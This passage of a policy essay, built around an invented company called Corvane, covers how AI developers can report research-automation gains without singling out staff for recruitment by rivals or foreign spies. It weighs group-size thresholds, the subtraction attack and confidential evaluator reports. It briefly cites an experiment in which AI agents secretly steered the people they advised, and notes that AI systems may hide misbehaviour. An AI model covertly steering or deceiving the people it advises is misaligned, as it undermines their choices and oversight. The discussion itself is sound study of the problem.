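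Compartments slow down work by citizens as well. The physicist Richard Feynman described running a calculation group at Los Alamos during the Second World War whose members did not know what they were calculating. They completed three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they completed nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. This is Feynman's own account of his group, and its members had also found better ways to organise the work. But AI research depends heavily on noticing that someone else's failed experiment explains one's own, and compartments keep researchers from hearing about each other's experiments.

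### The case for stricter vetting

People who favour stricter vetting reply that these drawbacks must be weighed against the harm from theft, which falls on the public as well as the company. In *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, Durns (2026) argues that America must do much more against spies, and that an adversary who cannot easily reach a technology will go after the people who make it. If so, staff will be in more danger as companies get better at guarding their model weights, and personnel security should grow along with other security measures.

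They also dispute the charge of prejudice. When Matthew Olsen, then an assistant attorney general, ended the China Initiative, he said he had seen no sign of bias in the Justice Department's decisions, though he accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. Chinese intelligence services have themselves chosen targets by origin, as the eight names in Ji's file show. An employer that ignores this out of politeness may fail to warn the employees most at risk.

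That last argument supports briefing people, but it is a weak reason to exclude them. If officers look for engineers with relatives in China, those engineers need to know what an approach looks like and whom to call, and they are unlikely to call a security office that already suspects them. Strict vetting is most defensible when it depends on what a person can access. Corvane could apply the same close checks to everyone who can see how the stability group rescues a failing run, wherever they were born, and leave the other 1,470 researchers mostly alone.

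## Reporting research gains without pointing to people

Corvane can check the thirty people in its stability group more closely, but it can also avoid drawing attention to them. Its automation report could give only company-wide averages, or break the figures down by task instead of by team. The company could also set a minimum group size, wait before publishing, leave out names, or show the details only to a regulator or auditor. These methods act at different steps between report and recruitment, and all of them withhold some information from readers who want the figures for good reasons.

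### Averages, tasks, delays and names

A large company can report a company-wide average without singling anyone out, which blocks the first step towards recruitment or coercion. At a start-up with thirty researchers, that average is effectively a team-level figure. Averages also hide differences within a company, such as a line of research that AI runs almost alone, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want more detail.

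Reporting gains by task category conceals which team made them only if several teams do that kind of work. This is true of coding but may not be true of serving models to users. Reporting this way also prevents readers from comparing teams. Safety researchers and the people who make models more capable both write code, run experiments and analyse data, so success rates for those tasks can't show which group is gaining more.

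Delay weakens the second and fifth steps. By the time the report appears, some members of the team will have moved, and a technique that gave a lead of a few weeks will be out of date. Delay does little to protect an engineer whose parents a government could threaten, because they will probably still be within its reach a year later. It also leaves readers most out of date when research is speeding up. With a six-month delay, Anthropic's readers would have learned in August 2026 that Claude led under 1% of the company's research, but by then the share had reached 26%.

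Removing names hinders the second step, but automation reports contain few names to remove. Anonymity matters more for the people a report describes. "An engineer" is safer than "the engineer who rescued the March run", and most readers lose nothing by the change. Removing the authors' names is worse for readers, who can't tell whether an anonymous author had a stake in the result.

No way of writing a report affects the third or fourth step directly. Once a recruiter has chosen someone, only personnel security can help.

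### How large a group has to be

Statistical agencies have long used minimum group sizes. The American agency that runs Medicare, for example, bars users of its data from publishing counts of one to ten patients, or percentages that would let a reader work out such a count. The rule is meant to stop readers from learning something about an individual patient.

A threshold of eleven would not protect Corvane's stability group, which has thirty members, because the recruiter only needs to learn which group to look at, not anything about an individual engineer. The minimum group size therefore has to be much larger than the one that suits medical data, and it depends on what outsiders can already find out. At Tarnwell, public sources had narrowed the search to four teams with 100 members in total. Publishing a single figure for all four teams would not help the rival narrow its search further,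 and its twenty approaches would still reach an average of five useful people.

Teams that do similar work are safer to merge, since a rival is more likely to have all of them on its list of likely teams. Suppose Tarnwell instead combined the key team with three teams that no rival would consider, and reported a large gain for the group of 100. A rival could compare that group with its own list of four likely teams and find only the key team in both. The group would meet a minimum size of 100 but give the key team no protection. Merging similar teams also makes the combined figure more meaningful to readers.

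### Comparing safety with capabilities

The conflict is hardest to resolve when overseers want to know whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research, which makes models more able. Chan and colleagues suggest it might not, because AI agents are easier to use on work whose results someone can check. Safety is harder to measure than capabilities, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour. But a safety team may be so small that reporting its gains could point to individuals. Some headings in OpenAI's credits for o1 covered only three or four people.

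The following figures for Corvane are invented. The speed-up is averaged over the people in each team, so 1.5 means they work one and a half times as fast with AI as without it.

| Team | People | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining research | 650 | 1.4 |
| Training stability | 30 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 620 | 1.5 |
| Serving models | 100 | 1.6 |
| *All capabilities research* | 1,400 | 1.51 |
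| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 50 | 1.2 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 40 | 1.0 |
| Red team | 10 | 3.0 |
| *All safety research* | 100 | 1.30 |
| *Whole company* | 1,500 | 1.50 |

With a minimum group size of 100, Corvane could publish the three lines in italics. These merged categories would answer the main question by showing that safety research gains 30% while capabilities research gains 51%, without revealing that the stability group or the red team stands out.

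Totals also hide the most worrying result in the table, which is that the people who oversee AI agents have gained nothing while the agents produce more work than before. An overseer would want to know this even if the total for safety looked good.

A merged figure can also change when no team has become faster. If Corvane tripled its red team from ten to thirty people and changed nothing else, the average for safety research would rise from 1.30 to 1.58 and overtake the average for capabilities research. Corvane could avoid this by calculating each year's average with the first year's team sizes, which it would not have to publish. It would be harder to stop the company from choosing flattering categories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety research and now improves products, so a company could count the people who work on it as either safety or capabilities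 staff.

### How subtraction undoes the protection

Suppose that Corvane also publishes a figure for pretraining and training stability together, which comes to 1.51 for 680 people. Some months later, a recruitment page mentions that the company's 650 pretraining researchers work 1.40 times as fast with AI. Both groups are far above the minimum of 100. But a reader can multiply each speed-up by the number of people and subtract:

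(680 × 1.51 − 650 × 1.40) ÷ 30 ≈ 3.9

The thirty people left over are the stability group, and the result is almost exactly their real figure of 4.0. The minimum group size must therefore apply to the difference between any two published groups as well as to the groups themselves. This is hard in practice because different departments may publish the two figures months apart.

If a table leaves one row blank but gives the other rows and the total, a reader can work out the missing number by subtraction. Statisticians usually blank out a second row as well, so that a reader can recover only the sum of the two.

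Rounding is an easier defence. If Corvane gave both speed-ups to one decimal place, as 1.5 and 1.4, the stability group's figure could be anything from about 1.5 to 5.9. With two decimal places, the range is only 3.7 to 4.1. The second decimal place is almost useless to an overseer, particularly if the numbers come from a staff survey. Withholding exact team sizes would help too, though Chan and colleagues want companies to record headcount by team. A company could collect speed-ups and headcounts without publishing them together.

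### When the safety team is too small

If Corvane had only thirty safety researchers, even the total for safety would fall below the minimum. A regulator could solve this by combining figures from several companies. Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals for confidential reporting in general, and the same method would work here. Three companies with forty safety researchers each would make a group of 120.

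A combined figure should cover at least three companies, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With three, two would have to share their figures to work out the third's. Readers would not see figures for named companies, so good progress at two developers could hide stalled safety research at the third.

Other measures don't use information about staff, so they don't point to anyone. For example, a company can test its AI on safety tasks and capabilities tasks, and compare how quickly it improves at each. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the easiest ways to compare the two kinds of research. However, good results on set tasks may not carry over to real research, and there are still too few tests of safety work.

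An outsider could also check how much computing power the company devotes to safety. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR had planned to verify this at Anthropic, but the check was dropped partway through the assessment. This figure would have addressed the overseers' concern without exposing any team, though it measures the resources the company puts into safety rather than what its safety researchers achieve.

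### One version for the evaluator and another for the public

Confidential delivery blocks the first step for anyone who doesn't see the confidential version. The most developed example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission, but the same procedure would suit automation figures.

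Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished information METR could publish. METR then wrote a single public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could ask METR to anonymize information instead of removing it. A finding about "one company" could then apply to any of the four, which protects the company in much the same way that merging categories protects a team.

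METR states at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This tells readers whether the missing evidence would have mattered, but it relies on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that it left out some interesting supporting details without noting the omissions, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR does not think the pilot provided robust accountability.

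A redaction statement also covers only what someone removed from a report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but the report relied substantially on evidence the company had never made public. METR did not assess whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

Anthropic defends this division of labour in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoning and conclusions. METR's team has begun to receive what Anthropic calls "employee-like access".

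This arrangement protects Anthropic's staff, but it makes outside evaluators worth approaching. METR's November assessment of Anthropic names four contributors. A rival that wanted to know how Anthropic automates research might approach them rather than search through the company's own staff. They probably couldn't explain how to rescue a training run, but they have seen evidence from several parts of the company. An evaluator who works with several companies can also compare those companies, which few employees can do. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, and limits on who knows what. Those limits are sensible, though a small organisation has fewer people to divide the knowledge between.

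### Whether the redactions protect anyone

Critics of confidential reporting worry that companies will use security as an excuse. Events in autumn 2026 give them some support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In public, the company described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. Its private estimate was also just under two, and the company thought the true number was probably lower, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator.

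The missing doubt mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. Protecting staff cannot justify leaving the doubt out, because it concerned a figure for the entire company and no recruiter could have used it to choose among Anthropic's employees.

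British MPs have had the same difficulty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. She repeated that the missing information could help other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

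Byrne's argument is strong with respect to rivals, because a committee doesn't train models. But every additional copy can leak, and foreign hackers have stolen sensitive personnel files from governments before. A leak would also release all the details at once, including those that a careful public report would have merged. Mowshowitz would have preferred less redaction, but thinks it was worth accepting if METR could not otherwise have published, and suggests that the US Congress demand the full version.

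Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that, without binding rules, publication is the only real check on AI companies, and that outside experts can find mistakes a company's own staff have missed. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in the article, complains that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". One reader replied that everyone wants accountability without leaks to rival laboratories or hostile states, and that the hard part is finding a practical way to get it.

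Keeping names out of the confidential version as well would help. Corvane could send a regulator the full table with the teams labelled A to G, and let an inspector see which team is which only at the company's offices. The regulator could still tell that one safety team had gained nothing, but a thief who copied the file would have to guess which team that was. Exact headcounts might identify the team, so the file should use ranges instead.

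The company could also state which redactions protect staff and which protect trade secrets. An evaluator could then check whether the details withheld to protect staff would help an outsider narrow down a list of employees. A company-wide speed-up figure would not, so protecting staff would not justify redacting it.

### What the law lets companies withhold

When a company publishes the documents that California's SB 53 requires, it may redact them to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The risk summaries it sends to the state are exempt from California's public records law.

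Employee safety is not on that list. A company that wanted to remove a team-level figure to protect its staff would probably call it a trade secret, which it might also be. Outsiders then couldn't tell whether the company removed the figure to protect its staff or its trade secrets.

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, was more explicit. It allowed a company to redact its published safety protocol to protect employee or customer privacy, trade secrets, or public safety. State officials could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law requires. But Hochul and the legislature had already agreed to amend the act to follow California's SB 53 more closely, and SB 53's list of grounds for redaction doesn't include employee privacy.

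Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice give their full safety documents to the EU's AI Office, unless national security law prevents it. When they publish summaries, they can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. This is similar to METR's arrangement, except that a public authority takes the evaluator's place.

None of the three requires a company to name researchers or to publish gains for each team. The RAISE Act, as signed, required a company to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and the European code calls for companies to set out who is responsible for serious risks at each level of the organisation, but a company can do both by job title. Publishing a detailed breakdown by team, with or without names, therefore goes beyond the current rules.

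### Naming the person responsible

The argument for naming somebody is that an organisation can easily spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. In other fields, the law deals with this by making a particular person answerable for a decision. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded American company must personally certify its financial reports. British banks must give their regulator a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and a public register lists those managers by name.

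AI research gives a further reason to do this, because as agents prepare more of the decisions, the people who approve them may stop thinking for themselves. In an experiment that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people whom the agents advised chose that option 86% of the time. An executive who has to sign for a decision, and may later have to explain it to a committee, has more reason to read the proposal closely. Signing doesn't guarantee a close reading, and Pistillo and colleagues also propose testing approvers with deliberately flawed proposals.

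Naming an executive carries much less risk of recruitment than identifying a research team. The chief executive and chief scientist are already publicly known, so naming them gives recruiters no new names. They may also know less than an engineer about how to rescue a failing training run. For example, Pip White signed Anthropic's letter to Parliament, and a rival learns nothing from that signature about how the company trains its models.

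The risk of violence is different, because signing an unpopular decision could make an executive more of a target. The attack on Sam Altman's home shows that this danger is real. But executives have accepted a public role, and a company can afford guards for a few of them, though hardly for 1,500 researchers.

If a law required Corvane to name whoever approves changes to a training run, the answer might be the head of the stability group, and her name would lead a recruiter to the other twenty-nine. Publishing only her job title would be almost as risky, because anyone could look it up on a career site. Corvane could avoid this by making its chief scientist publicly answerable for those decisions and recording her approval in a file that an inspector can read.
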